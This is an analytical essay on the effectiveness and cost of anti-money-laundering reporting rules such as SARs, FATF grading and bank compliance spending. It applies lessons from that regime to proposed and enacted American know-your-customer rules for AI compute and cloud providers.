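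A compliance officer who files 200 SARs a year may never hear about any of them, though she will hear from the examiner if she misses one. Because she doesn't know which reports helped, she can't learn to file better ones, and the sensible response is to file more. Takáts's remedies don't address this problem, because the bank in his model already knows how good its signal is. In March 2025 the IRS began a programme to give banks feedback on their reports, which may help, but the IRS is only one of the agencies that use them.

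### Compute duties that punish a missed case

The Commerce Department's dormant January 2024 proposal would have created similar incentives, because it covered any large training job for a foreign customer that "could" produce a model useful for cyberattacks. This test is very broad for general-purpose training, since a model that writes good software can usually also find flaws in it. Providers would have faced penalties for failing to report, but none for reporting a harmless customer.

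The provider's signal would also have been poor, because the provider cannot normally see what a customer's model is learning to do. Suppose it can tell worrying training from ordinary training only 60% of the time, and one job in 100 is worrying. Only 1.5% of the jobs that look worrying would then be worrying, compared with 1% of jobs picked at random. Takáts derives a condition that must hold for any fine, however high, to produce selective reports. With these numbers, monitoring a job must cost less than half as much as filing a report on it. If the signal is right 90% of the time, monitoring can cost nearly eight times as much as filing.

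The proposal's size threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have kept the number of reports small. Few customers train anything so large, and officials could easily have read a report on every one of them. Defensive filing does little harm when there are a few dozen reports, but it would matter if Commerce kept the word "could" and either lowered the threshold or left it alone while such runs became common.

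Egan and Heim's advice to impose substantial penalties early, drawn from the Bank of Boston case, needs a similar qualification. In Takáts's account, the first penalties improve reporting, but reporting later gets worse if regulators keep raising them. A compute regulator could also tell providers from the start what became of each report, since few enough customers would be above such a threshold to make this feasible.

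Under the presumption of knowledge in the November 2026 rule, a chip seller with an unresolved red flag has to apply for a licence, give up the sale or get an answer that resolves the doubt. The first two are expensive, so sellers are unlikely to flood BIS with doubtful cases the way banks flood FinCEN, and have more reason to accept a thin answer. A standard letter from a data centre saying it has no restricted customers would cost almost nothing, and how much it protects the seller will depend on what BIS accepts as resolving a red flag.

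Flags under this rule are also more likely to be correct than flags from a search for dangerous models, because BIS is looking for something it believes is already fairly common. Suppose one foreign data centre in ten serves such companies above the limit. If a check caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, two thirds of its flags would be correct.

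## Whether the reporting reduces crime

A report on a real launderer reduces crime only if the authorities act on it and the criminal then loses something he can't easily replace. Investigators search bank reports every day, and some searches lead to an arrest or a seizure. It is much harder to tell whether this makes fraud, drug dealing or bribery less common.

Officials disagree about what the rules should reduce. The economist Joras Ferwerda took part in an EU-funded project that interviewed policy makers and prosecutors across the Union. In *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* (2018), he reports that some interviewees named laundering itself as the target, others named drug crime or tax evasion, and a few simply wanted to comply with FATF's recommendations, which a country can do without reducing crime.

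The number of reports is also not enough to tell whether reporting reduces crime. Ferwerda points out that if banks file more SARs, laundering may have increased, or banks may have become better at noticing it, and better detection could in turn have driven some laundering away.

### Pol's estimate

Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) is the most quoted assessment of the regime. It relies on the interdiction rate, the share of criminal money that authorities seize or recover. According to its central passage, quoted in the economics blog post *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (Marginal Revolution, 2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, or 0.1%. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, over a hundred times what authorities recover, and pay another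 $8 billion in penalties.

Pol's $3 trillion figure goes back to a report for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (Pietschmann and Walker, 2011) pooled earlier studies and put all criminal proceeds at 3.6% of world GDP, or $2.1 trillion in 2009. Pol cites that report and the World Bank's figure for world GDP in 2017, which was about $81 trillion. Since 3.6% of $81 trillion is $2.9 trillion, his figure appears to be the old percentage applied to a larger economy, with no newer information about crime.

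The percentage is uncertain. Pietschmann and Walker give a range of 2.3% to 5.5%, advise caution, and say there is no gold-standard method of estimating laundering. Many of the estimates they pooled had already been compared with the range of 2% to 5% of GDP that the head of the International Monetary Fund offered in 1998.

For the $3 billion, Pol's references include the accounts of the two American federal forfeiture funds and a Europol study of asset recovery. The UN report gives a rough check. It says that authorities seize and freeze "probably around 0.2%" of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. It estimates that money at $1.6 trillion, so the amount seized would be about $3.2 billion. The two sources nearly agree on the sum, then, and Pol's rate is lower because he divides by all criminal proceeds, including cash that criminals spend without ever laundering it.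 (Elsewhere in the paper he says criminals may keep up to 99.95%, which would halve his rate again.)

The table changes Pol's inputs one at a time, using the UN percentages and world GDP of $81 trillion.

| Input | Criminal money | Recovered | Interdiction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pol's figures | $3 trillion | $3 billion | 0.10% |
| Proceeds at the top of the UN range (5.5% of GDP) | $4.5 trillion | $3 billion | 0.07% |
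| Proceeds at the bottom of the UN range (2.3%) | $1.9 trillion | $3 billion | 0.16% |
| Only money available for laundering (2.7%) | $2.2 trillion | $3 billion | 0.14% |
| Only laundering by drug traffickers and other transnational crime groups (1%) | $0.8 trillion | $3 billion | 0.37% |
| Authorities recover three times as much | $3 trillion | $9 billion | 0.30% |

Even combining the two rows most favorable to the authorities gives a recovery rate of only about 1%. That is an overestimate, because it divides recoveries from every kind of crime by the proceeds of only a few kinds. The Europol study that Pol cites also found a rate of about 1% for the EU, counting a narrower set of criminal markets than the UN did. So Pol is right that authorities recover very little, even after any plausible correction to his data.

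His cost figure is much less certain. His references point to surveys by LexisNexis, which sells compliance data and software. One survey put the annual cost to South African financial firms at $2.05 billion. If the world spent the same share of GDP, the total would be around $450 billion. At the share implied by the $40.7 billion that Egan and Heim quote for American institutions, it would be about $130 billion. Firms may not know their own costs. According to Ferwerda, when the British Treasury asked 1,000 firms for their costs, 60 replied and one tried to estimate them.

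### A European account that seems to agree

Ferwerda's own cost-benefit analysis appears to support Pol, since its estimated costs are also nearly a hundred times what authorities confiscate. He surveyed ministries, financial intelligence units, supervisors, prosecutors and firms in the 27 countries then in the EU. No country could provide all the figures, so he combined their answers into a model country of 10 million people, which spends about €44 million a year on AML and confiscates €474,000.

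Ferwerda's and Pol's ratios of costs to recoveries agree by coincidence. Ferwerda's costs, applied to the whole EU, come to €2.2 billion, or about 0.017% of the EU's GDP in 2010. At the same share of GDP, the world would spend roughly $14 billion, about a twentieth of Pol's $300 billion. Ferwerda's confiscations are also about a twentieth of Pol's, relative to GDP, so the two errors (or differences of definition) cancel out in the ratio.

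The €44 million cost estimate may well be too low. Half of it is what firms spend, which Ferwerda estimated from a Dutch figure for 2007. He notes that a German study would put firms' spending at €93 million instead of €22 million, which would raise the total to €115 million. His figure for supervision could be anywhere between €0.3 million and €112 million.

Only Bulgaria, Cyprus and Latvia supplied usable totals for confiscations, and most of their convictions were for self-laundering, where the launderer had also committed the original crime. A court could often have confiscated that money for the original crime, so Ferwerda counts only a portion of each total, equal to the share of convictions for laundering someone else's money. This adjustment reduces Latvia's 2008 total from €8.1 million to zero.

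The adjustment is sound in principle, since money that the state would have taken anyway is not a benefit of AML. But bank reports must have exposed some self-launderers. Without the adjustment, the estimate from the same three countries would be about €18 million a year in confiscations for the model country, and costs would be only two and a half times that amount.

Ferwerda also made an error in the opposite direction. His footnoted figures produce exactly €474,000 if one adds up each country's three or four years of data, but not if one averages them. The yearly amount on his own method is therefore closer to €150,000, which makes the ratio about 300 to one. Because his result can be 2.5 or 300 depending on how one treats data from three small countries, it does not independently support Pol's ratio.

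Ferwerda presents his numbers as illustrations and marks five benefits "unknown". Two of these, less laundering and less of the crime behind it, are the main reasons for the rules. He concludes that governments must decide whether to spend the €44 million, and give up some privacy, for benefits nobody has estimated.

### What a recovery rate leaves out

Suppose that without AML rules criminals would earn $6 trillion a year and authorities would seize $6 billion of it. Now suppose the rules deter enough crime to cut proceeds to $3 trillion and seizures to $3 billion. The interdiction rate is 0.1% in both cases, even though the rules have halved crime. Nobody believes the actual effect is this large, but the example shows that a low interdiction rate is consistent with the rules having a large effect on crime or none.

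Rules can discourage crime even when they recover no money. A corrupt official who cannot explain a deposit may take a smaller bribe or have to pay a professional launderer, whose fee reduces what the bribe is worth. Prison also stops some people from committing crimes for a while, whether or not anybody finds their money. In the ACC Docket interview *"Almost Completely Ineffective" Money Laundering Regulations*, Pol accepts that officials "rightly claim success" when suspicious activity reports lead to more arrests and seizures, but he thinks these successes are too small to matter to criminal enterprises as a whole.

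The rate can also overstate the effect of the rules, because forfeiture funds include money seized without a bank report, such as $200,000 that police find in the boot of a car.

In *Uncomfortable truths*, Pol (2018) calls interdiction an "interim proxy" for effectiveness and says that some of the data are poorly substantiated. In his 2020 paper, he says that his findings "cannot be definitive", but also that the global system "does not make us safe from crime", which a recovery rate cannot establish. He makes a better argument about who should produce the evidence. Governments have imposed these costs for decades without setting a target for reducing crime, so it seems fair to ask them, rather than their critics, to show what the public has received.

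### Why nobody can measure the total

Levi, Reuter and Halliday, three of the researchers who have studied the regime longest, think the available data cannot show whether it works. In *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?* (2018; CTF is counter-terrorist financing), they say there are no credible estimates of how much money criminals launder, in the world or in any one country, or of most of the harms that the rules are supposed to prevent. Without starting estimates, a government cannot show that it has reduced laundering or those harms.

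This objection applies to Pol as much as to FATF, because Levi and colleagues do not find his $3 trillion estimate credible. It weakens any claim about trends more than his claim about recoveries, which would hold for almost any figure for criminal proceeds.

Some people do make claims about trends. El Khoury (2026), in *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*, reviews a book by the journalist Oliver Bullough, *Everybody Loves Our Dollars*, for the IMF's magazine. El Khoury, a lawyer at the IMF, reports Bullough's argument that laundering is still about 2% to 5% of world GDP, as it was in the old estimates, and that decades of effort have therefore not curtailed it. But the 2% to 5% *is* the old estimate. Few people have measured it afresh, and a number that writers copy from one decade to the next will look stable whatever criminals do. (Reuter was already complaining in 1984 about official crime figures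 that survive because nobody checks them.)

Even with a reliable figure for laundering, researchers would still need to know how much harm it does. Ferwerda found 25 effects of laundering on the economy and the financial sector described in the literature, from distorted house prices to corruption, but hardly any had empirical support. Some sources list benefits, such as more credit. He also cites Geiger and Wuensch, who concluded that detecting laundering is at best weakly connected to catching people for the underlying crime.

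The other way to judge a policy is to compare places that have it with places that don't. This is hard for AML because pressure from FATF led nearly every country to adopt similar rules within about two decades, and the few that held out tended to be poor, at war or otherwise unlike the rest. Comparing periods is no easier. American property crime has fallen by more than half since the early 1990s, while suspicious activity reports have multiplied, but criminologists have many other explanations for the fall, and nobody has isolated any effect of the reports.

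Levi (2022), in *Perceptions of Money Laundering and of the Legitimacy of AML*, observes that politicians and regulators typically assume the controls work and their benefits exceed their costs. The assumption is understandable, since no one can produce a figure that contradicts it.

### Colombia, the United States and Mexico

Researchers have had more success with narrower questions, where a rule took effect on a known date and affected some places more than others. The clearest example is Colombia, which introduced a system called SARLAFT in 2008 to keep drug money out of its banks. In *Drug money and bank lending*, Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams (2026) compare municipalities with heavy and light drug trafficking before and after the change. Bank deposits fell in the municipalities with heavy trafficking.

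They find that banks that had collected many of their deposits in trafficking areas had less money to lend, and cut lending in other municipalities by more than banks that got their deposits elsewhere. According to a 2019 version of the paper, this happened even in places with little or no trafficking. An earlier draft also reports lower employment and fewer firms where the affected banks cut lending, and lower sales and investment at small firms that depended on those banks.

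This is good evidence that AML rules can change what happens to dirty money, but it doesn't show that traffickers sold less cocaine. The results fit what one would expect if traffickers wanted to avoid banks' questions. The money that left the banks may have gone into cash, land or the accounts of relatives in other towns, and some of it may have belonged to honest shopkeepers who found the new paperwork too much trouble.

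Another weakness is that the rule came in the same year as the global financial crisis, so any other shock that hit trafficking areas, or the banks that relied on them, could be mistaken for an effect of the rule. Comparing banks that lend in the same places reduces this problem but cannot eliminate it.

An American study starts with enforcement. Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume (2020), in *Anti-money laundering enforcement, banks, and the real economy*, use a tightening of AML enforcement that was disproportionately expensive for small banks. In counties prone to laundering, small banks left and large banks did more business. The number of small businesses then rose, as did property prices, and there were gains in wages and jobs in businesses that serve local customers. (A later version has the title *Weight of Compliance* (2026).)

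If enforcement had driven out a lot of dirty money, the local economy might have shrunk. Ağca and colleagues favour the explanation that property prices rose because households had more to spend, but criminals moving their money from bank accounts into houses could also have raised prices. The study measured banks, prices and jobs, not laundering, and a county can be classed as prone to laundering without the researchers knowing how much took place there in any year. The study's firmest finding is that small banks withdrew.

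*Banking and Crime* examines how drug cartels affected banks in Mexican municipalities. It finds that before 2006, a cartel's arrival caused a steep increase in local bank deposits. Banks opened more branches in those places but lent less there. The study suggests that the banks knew something about where the money came from. Mexico already had AML rules at the time, so the rules did not keep all cartel money out of the banks. The study cannot show how much they kept out, if any, because it has no Mexican municipalities without AML rules for comparison.

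The Mexican deposits also matter for the interdiction rate, because money that a cartel puts in a local bank leaves a record that an investigator can find later, whereas money moved through barter or an informal network leaves much less of one. If Colombia's rule pushed drug money out of the banks, it made that money harder to use and probably also harder to trace. El Khoury similarly complains that most of the regime's controls apply to regulated firms, while much laundering takes place through mispriced trade and informal transfers that banks never see.

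None of these studies measures crime itself. Two of them show money or banks moving in response to AML pressure, so the rules probably have some effect. But that movement also makes it hard to know whether criminals ended up worse off.

### What official reviewers have concluded

GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed the reporting requirements in 1981, eleven years after the Bank Secrecy Act. Its review, *Bank Secrecy Act Reporting Requirements Have Not Yet Met Expectations*, found that the reports were "not widely used" and that nobody knew how useful they could be to investigators. GAO gave the Treasury two or three years to show that the reports' value justified their cost, and said Congress should repeal the requirements if the Treasury could not.

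The finding partly reflected conditions at the time. Regulators were barely enforcing the duty to report, so the database contained few reports, and agents had little reason to learn to use it. Agents use it far more today. But the Treasury never produced the overall comparison of costs and benefits that GAO wanted, and Congress expanded the regime without it in 1986. GAO's later work on the subject is mostly about whether agencies search the reports and record the results, rather than whether to keep requiring them.

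FATF has graded effectiveness since 2014. Before then, its assessors mainly checked whether a country had passed the right laws. They now also judge eleven outcomes, such as whether banks take suitable precautions and whether the state confiscates criminal property, and grade each from low to high. In a 2022 review, FATF said that 97% of the 120 jurisdictions it had assessed scored low or moderate on preventing laundering through the private sector.

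But a better grade would not show that a country has less crime. Assessors compare things like investigations, convictions and amounts confiscated with the risks that the country faces. In 2016 they gave the United States the top mark for confiscation, though on any of the estimates above, American authorities recover a small part of what criminals earn. Pol argues that FATF puts "outcome" labels on activities, and he quotes Levi and colleagues, who say that the ratings bear little resemblance to what social scientists mean by an evaluation. They are right, because counting prosecutions measures a country's effort rather than its effect on crime.

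Prosecution figures can be misleading. Judge and Kashyap cite research by the law professor Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar on the 1990s, when prosecutors often added laundering charges to fairly minor drug cases, which led to much longer sentences. The AML statistics for those years would have looked impressive, though most of the people imprisoned were not the ones Congress meant to target.

Judge and Kashyap (2024) think that the American system is an "obvious improvement" on having no AML rules at all, and that several indicators suggest it falls far short of what is possible. The first judgement is plausible, because a country where anyone could deposit a suitcase of cash without giving a name would be convenient for criminals, and foreign banks would probably refuse to deal with its banks. But the word "obvious" suggests that they had no measurement to cite, and a comparison with no rules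 is of limited use to a legislator deciding whether to add or remove a duty.

### No effect, no measured effect, or too small an effect

Critics of AML often move between three claims as if they were the same.

The boldest claim is that the reporting has no effect. Pol comes close to saying this when he calls the system "almost completely ineffective", and a reader of the Marginal Revolution post, with "Fraud" in its title, could easily come away believing it. The evidence suggests that the reporting does change criminals' behaviour. Deposits fell in Colombia's trafficking areas, and people in the United States split their cash into smaller deposits to avoid a report. Agents also trace particular convictions to particular SARs. It remains unproven, even with a 0.1% recovery rate, that the reporting has no effect on the amount of crime.

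The claim that nobody has measured the effect of the regime as a whole on crime is correct, or very nearly so. Levi and colleagues explain why, and neither GAO nor FATF has filled the gap. This is a serious criticism of governments that have had since 1970 to collect the data. But it isn't evidence that the regime has failed, because a success would also have gone unmeasured.

The third claim, that the effect is too small for the price, matters most for proportionality, and judging it requires an estimate of how large an effect would be enough. Ferwerda's model country spends €44 million on 10 million people, or €4.40 each. The rules would break even there if they prevented €4.40 of harm per person per year, leaving aside lost privacy and the trouble caused to honest customers. That seems a low bar, but it is higher at Pol's level of spending. Pietschmann and Walker report that drug abuse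 costs society about twice what organised crime earns from drugs. If the same were true of crime generally, which is a large assumption, $300 billion of compliance would break even by preventing $150 billion of criminal income, or 5% of the $3 trillion. At the $14 billion that Ferwerda's costs imply for the world, preventing about 0.2% would be enough.

Estimates of criminal proceeds range from 2.3% to 5.5% of GDP, so no existing method could detect a 5% fall in those proceeds. The published figures would look the same whether reporting had reduced crime enough to justify its cost or had not reduced it at all. Anyone who says that the benefits clearly exceed the costs, or clearly do not, is relying on a belief about deterrence that cannot be checked against the data.

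The break-even calculation also treats the regime as a whole, although governments can expand or cut parts of it. Rules that are worthwhile overall can still produce many worthless reports. Banks and credit unions now file about twice as many SARs as banks did in 2018, and justifying the increase would require evidence that the additional reports prevent additional crime. It would also help to compare other uses of the money. In a commentary titled *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, the British security think tank RUSI asks whether some of the resources spent on low-value reports should go to real-time information sharing between firms and police, as in the anti-scam centres in Singapore and Australia. RUSI calls early results exciting and says these schemes are "arguably" better value. That is a reasonable guess, but supporters of the SAR made a similar one in 1996, and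 testing it will require measuring a baseline before the new schemes start.

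## What the duties cost and who bears the cost

Published estimates of the cost of bank reporting differ widely. Most count only what firms spend and leave out the harm to customers who lose an account or whose details leak.

### What banks spend

The most careful figures come from GAO's 2020 review, in which auditors estimated, task by task, what eleven banks and credit unions spent on compliance in 2018. The totals ranged from about $14,000 at a small credit union to about $21 million at a bank with more than $50 billion in assets. GAO counted software, outside contractors and staff time, including time that tellers and branch managers spent on the rules. It estimated $15 million for one bank whose compliance department had a budget of $13 million, so the method does not seem to miss much direct spending.

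The smallest institutions spent about 2% of their operating expenses on compliance, compared with 0.6% at the largest. This is partly because software costs little more to run for a million customers than for a thousand, while the smallest firms often do the same work by hand. In 2018 FinCEN sent banks 28 lists of names to look for in their records. One credit union searched for each name individually, which took about eight hours a list, or 224 hours over the year, and accounted for almost a third of its compliance costs. Most of the other ten institutions needed an hour or less per list. Two community banks checked several thousand wire transfers by hand, while two of the largest banks each checked more than a million mostly automatically.

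On average, customer checks took 29% of compliance costs and reports took 28%. The rest went to software, training, audits, written policies and smaller duties. GAO's summary describes the 29% as the cost of verifying identity, but that figure also includes finding beneficial owners, rating each customer's risk and keeping that information up to date. The averages give a credit union with a few staff the same weight as a bank with more than $100 billion in assets.

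Customer checks cost an average of $15 per new account, ranging from $5 to $44. They took staff about half an hour for a personal account and over an hour for a business account, for which staff often had to establish who owned the business. The 2016 rule on beneficial owners also brought one-off costs. A credit union that opened one company account in 2018 spent less than $100 preparing for the rule, and a bank that opened more than 36,000 spent an estimated $3.7 million.

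### What a report costs

A SAR cost between $309 and $17,773 at the banks GAO studied. The lowest cost was at a bank that mostly reported structuring, which took its staff less than two hours a case. The highest was at a small bank that filed only two SARs that year, both about possible fraud involving older customers, and spent about 80 hours on each.

Monitoring accounts and investigating alerts accounted for 83% of the cost of this work, and writing and filing the SAR for only about 7%. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 of them and filed nine SARs, at a cost of $4,088 per SAR, or about $5 per alert. A higher SAR threshold would therefore reduce a bank's costs by a much smaller percentage than it reduced filings, unless the bank's software also raised fewer alerts.

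CTRs are much cheaper, at $3 to $12 each and $7 on average. At $7, the 21.5 million CTRs that firms filed in fiscal year 2025 would have cost them about $150 million. Doubling the threshold, which FinCEN expected to eliminate 65% of CTRs, would save about $100 million of that. The SARs in GAO's sample cost about $800 each, weighting banks by the number they filed. At that price, the 2.19 million SARs that banks and credit unions filed in 2025 would have cost about $1.8 billion. The case for a higher CTR threshold rests more on privacy and clutter than on money.

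### From eleven banks to billions of dollars

The large totals in public debate come from elsewhere. The table sets them beside GAO's figures.

| Source of estimate | Firms and year | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 11 US banks and credit unions, 2018 | $14,000 to $21 million each | Auditors' count of direct costs |
| Bank Policy Institute | 19 large US banks, 2017 | $2.4 billion in all | Banks' own figures, which their advocacy group collected |
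| Vendor estimate that Egan and Heim cite | US financial institutions, 2022 | $40.7 billion | Survey, scaled up |
| LexisNexis Risk Solutions | Financial institutions worldwide, 2022 | $274.1 billion | Survey of compliance managers, scaled up |

American banks have operating expenses of roughly half a trillion dollars a year. If every bank spent 0.6% of its operating expenses on compliance, as the largest bank GAO reviewed did, the total would be about $3 billion. At 2%, it would be $10 billion. The vendor estimate is about four times the higher total and fourteen times the lower one.

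Some of the gap arises because the vendor figure covers other kinds of firms as well as banks, while GAO left out sanctions screening, office space and fines. GAO also chose banks that had not recently faced formal enforcement over money laundering, which can force a bank into years of expensive compliance fixes. Fines explain little of the gap, since the federal government imposed about $5.2 billion for these violations between 2009 and 2015, or less than $1 billion a year. GAO's sample probably does understate spending at big banks. The nineteen banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey spent an average of about $126 million each, six times as much as the biggest spender in GAO's sample.

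Most of this evidence is compatible with a total of around $10 billion for American banks, but that figure is a guess, because nobody has surveyed a representative sample. The vendors have a commercial interest in making compliance look expensive, and a survey of managers multiplies any error in their guesses by the number of firms in the country. Pol's ratio of costs to recoveries relies on the same kind of survey. Even less is known about compliance costs at firms other than banks, which FinCEN proposed in 2025 to survey.

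### Customers whom banks turn away

Ten of the eleven banks told GAO they did not charge customers directly for compliance. All but the largest saved money by declining some kinds of business instead. At least six offered no accounts to money services businesses. Five did not offer online banking or online account opening, partly for the same reason. One small community bank decided against a branch near a college campus because it worried about the risk and cost of monitoring the many international students there.

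None of those students needed to have done anything suspicious. The bank was de-risking, which means refusing or dropping a whole group of customers to avoid compliance risk. This is often sensible for the bank. If a remittance shop's account earns $1,000 a year and costs $1,500 to monitor, the bank loses $500 even if the shop is honest, and could lose far more if it is not. A higher fee could cover the monitoring, and one credit union in GAO's sample did charge its money services customers a monthly fee towards the cost. A fee is less help with the risk of a large penalty, because no remittance shop can pay enough to insure a bank against one.

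The shops' customers, many of them migrants who send money home, then pay more or turn to informal channels that file no reports. An earlier GAO survey, which did use a representative sample, estimated that between 22% and 43% of American banks had accounts for money transmitters from 2014 to 2016. About a third of those banks limited the number of such accounts, most often saying that compliance costs had made the accounts unprofitable. GAO could not generalise this part of the result.

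Charities that work in dangerous places have similar trouble. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, which campaigns on the subject, found that about two-thirds of American charities working abroad had difficulty with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, and closed accounts were much rarer. Delays can still ruin urgent projects, such as providing winter shelter.

The number of poor people the rules exclude is harder to estimate. In the World Bank's 2017 survey of adults without an account, about a fifth said they lacked the necessary documents, while about two-thirds said they had too little money. So customer checks keep some people out, but most people without an account would probably still not have one if the checks disappeared. In a 2023 strategy on de-risking, the Treasury concluded that profit was the main reason banks drop customers. The rules still contribute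 to this, since monitoring is one of the costs that make small accounts unprofitable.

### When the files leak

A customer who keeps her account may still be in the government's database without knowing it. In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and the journalists' consortium ICIJ published the FinCEN Files, stories based on more than 2,100 leaked SARs that covered about $2 trillion in transactions between 1999 and 2017. A senior FinCEN adviser who had passed SARs to a journalist pleaded guilty and received a six-month prison sentence in 2021.

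The stories were strongly in the public interest, because they described how large banks reported suspicions about customers and then kept moving those customers' money. But a SAR records a bank's suspicion, and the $2 trillion is the value of transactions that banks found suspicious, some of which were lawful. A person named in a leaked SAR has little chance of clearing her name, because no court has heard the accusation.

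The adviser had authorised access, so stronger defences against outsiders would not have stopped her. Hundreds of agencies search the database, so FinCEN has to trust many people. The intrusion by outsiders in November 2026 exposed a different weakness. In both cases, the possible harm grows with the number of reports on file, including the millions that no investigator will open. Estimates of compliance costs do not include this harm, and it is hard to see how they could.

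### Changes to the rules

FATF began a study of its standards' unintended consequences in 2021 and named four: de-risking, financial exclusion, undue pressure on charities, and harm to human rights such as due process. It attributed them mainly to countries and firms applying the standards wrongly. This explanation is only partly convincing, because FATF's grades and public list give cautious officials good reason to demand more than the standards require, and banks have good reason to do more than officials demand.

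In February 2025 FATF revised its standards to address this. It replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate" in its central recommendation on risk, and told countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where risks are lower. Previously, countries could choose whether to allow them. It also told supervisors to look out for firms that do more than the risks require. A bank can now cite the standard when it accepts an employer's letter instead of a passport for a small account. It will probably accept such letters only if its examiner agrees, and the revision is too recent to know how many examiners will.

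The United States has moved in a similar direction. Under a law that took effect in January 2021, firms should direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones, and in April 2026 FinCEN proposed new programme rules to steer their effort that way. If examiners follow the proposal, a restaurant with a predictable cash business should receive less scrutiny. The remittance shop may be no better off, because banks regard it as high-risk and would put more effort into watching it, making its account even less profitable. A rule can therefore lower costs for most customers while making it harder to reduce account closures.

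In September 2026 American officials also issued a statement on what banks may tell customers about suspicious activity. Banks often close accounts without telling customers why, because staff are afraid of breaking the ban on revealing a SAR. The ban does not cover the underlying transactions, so a bank can ask the restaurant owner why a machinery exporter paid her $60,000. Asking takes little effort and might spare the bank a report or let the owner keep her account. The statement cannot lift the ban, which is set by statute.

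### The price of checking a cloud customer

Estimates for compute are even cruder. In its cost analysis for the proposed rule on foreign cloud customers, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security assumed that an employee could collect, verify and record a customer's identity in 20 minutes, or $39 a check. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition called this estimate far too low in its comments, and cited a survey in which global banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review.

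The coalition's figure comes from Fenergo, a company that sells customer-checking software to banks. Nearly all the banks in its 2022 survey had between 500 and 3,000 full-time staff on this work, and most did 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. A bank with 1,000 such staff and 3,000 monthly reviews would complete three per employee each month. Those must largely be reviews of complicated corporate clients, which took the banks between 31 and 210 days. A hosting company that signs up a foreign student for one small server has a much simpler job, and its cost is closer to the $5 to $44 that GAO found for opening an ordinary bank account.

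Commerce's 20 minutes still looks too short. American banks had been checking identities for about fifteen years when GAO studied them, and they needed half an hour for a person and over an hour for a company. At Commerce's rate of pay, about $117 an hour, that is about $59 for a person and at least $117 for a company. A company that rents an AI cluster may have owners in several countries, and tracing them could take days. Commerce allowed the same 20 minutes for a provider to report a foreign customer's large training run. That may also be too little, since FinCEN's time estimate for a SAR was less than a tenth of what banks reported.

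The totals are just as uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the whole proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year and affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The upper count includes all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though the bureau thought that most of them did not resell cloud services. If each firm checked 1,000 new customers a year, the checks alone would cost about $72 million. The bureau also miscalculated the government's own cost. It gave $409,200 for two officials each to spend ten hours on each of 500 notifications at $102.30 an hour, but the correct total is just over $1 million.

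The coalition made a stronger case about start-up costs. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to build an identity-checking system. The company would have to redesign its sign-up process to accept identity documents and live photographs, then store them securely for years. Commerce had estimated that a firm would need an average of 274 hours, or about seven weeks of one person's time, to learn about the rule, develop a programme and put it into practice.

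The $1 million estimate is weak evidence because it comes from a single unnamed company that opposed the rule. Even if it is right, the cost per customer depends on the size of the company. Spread over ten years, $1 million adds $100 per customer at a firm that signs up 1,000 customers a year, and $1,000 at a firm that signs up 100. An operator that rents out only large AI clusters avoids most of this expense because it sells through contracts, so its sales staff can ask for documents by email and need no automated system.

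Commerce had no figure for the rule's benefits to compare with these costs. It said it lacked the data to calculate their monetary value precisely, though it thought the damage from attacks was "undoubtedly high".

### Few large customers, but many to ask

Egan and Heim expected a high threshold to keep the burden low because few customers would cross it. The prices above mostly support this. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, renting 10,000 of them for the 117 days needed to reach 10²⁶ operations costs about $56 million. A $4,500 review would add less than 0.01 per cent. Even if 50 customers a year crossed the threshold and each needed a $100,000 investigation, the total would be $5 million. The provider also knows from its bills which customers are close to the threshold, so it need not examine every customer to find them.

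The claim depends on the duty starting at the threshold, and neither of the official American schemes works quite that way. The 2024 proposal required identity checks on every foreign customer and applied its threshold only to the reports. The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of only 758 H100s and applies it to all customers from restricted countries combined, so an operator has to know where a customer's owners are before it can tell whether that customer counts toward the threshold.

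Suppose a data centre has 5,000 H100s and 5,000 business customers. Checking the ownership of every customer would cost about $585,000 if each check took an hour at Commerce's rate of pay, and $2.5 million at the lowest price in the Fenergo survey. Suppose also that the 50 largest customers use 4,300 of the chips and the other 4,950 share the remaining 700. The operator could then check only the largest 50. If none of them is from a restricted country, the other customers cannot exceed the limit even if they all are. At the highest Fenergo price, the 50 reviews would cost $225,000, about a quarter of 1% of what the chips earn in a year at $2 an hour each.

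That would bring the rule close to what Egan and Heim had in mind, provided BIS accepts it. But a cautious exporter, who has to keep records of the data centre's checks, may insist on seeing all 5,000. Several firms may also pay for the same checks, because Katten advises those who operate, finance and supply foreign data centres to look into the customers, and each may want its own assurance. BIS announced the rule without estimating what this would cost.

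The main control does not affect the smallest operators, because a site with fewer than 758 H100s cannot provide more than the limit unless it is linked to other sites. These operators will still have to answer their suppliers' questions.

### Small providers and trade secrets

Most of the proposed 2024 duties had no such threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered exempting small firms but decided against it because it thought attackers could use an unregulated small provider to reach the wider network. It did propose letting resellers adopt the identity programme of the provider whose services they sold, which would have helped many of them. Firms with good defences against abuse could also apply to be excused from the checks, but applying would have taken legal and technical work, which large firms can more easily afford.

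Banks' experience suggests that the smaller cloud firms had reason to worry. Compliance took more than three times as large a share of expenses at the smallest banks GAO studied as at the largest, and small banks withdrew from American counties prone to laundering when enforcement became more expensive. Commerce believed that four large companies already dominated the cloud market, and a rule with high fixed costs would probably strengthen them. Officials who want to monitor compute might welcome that, since fewer companies are easier to supervise, but customers would have less choice and might pay more.

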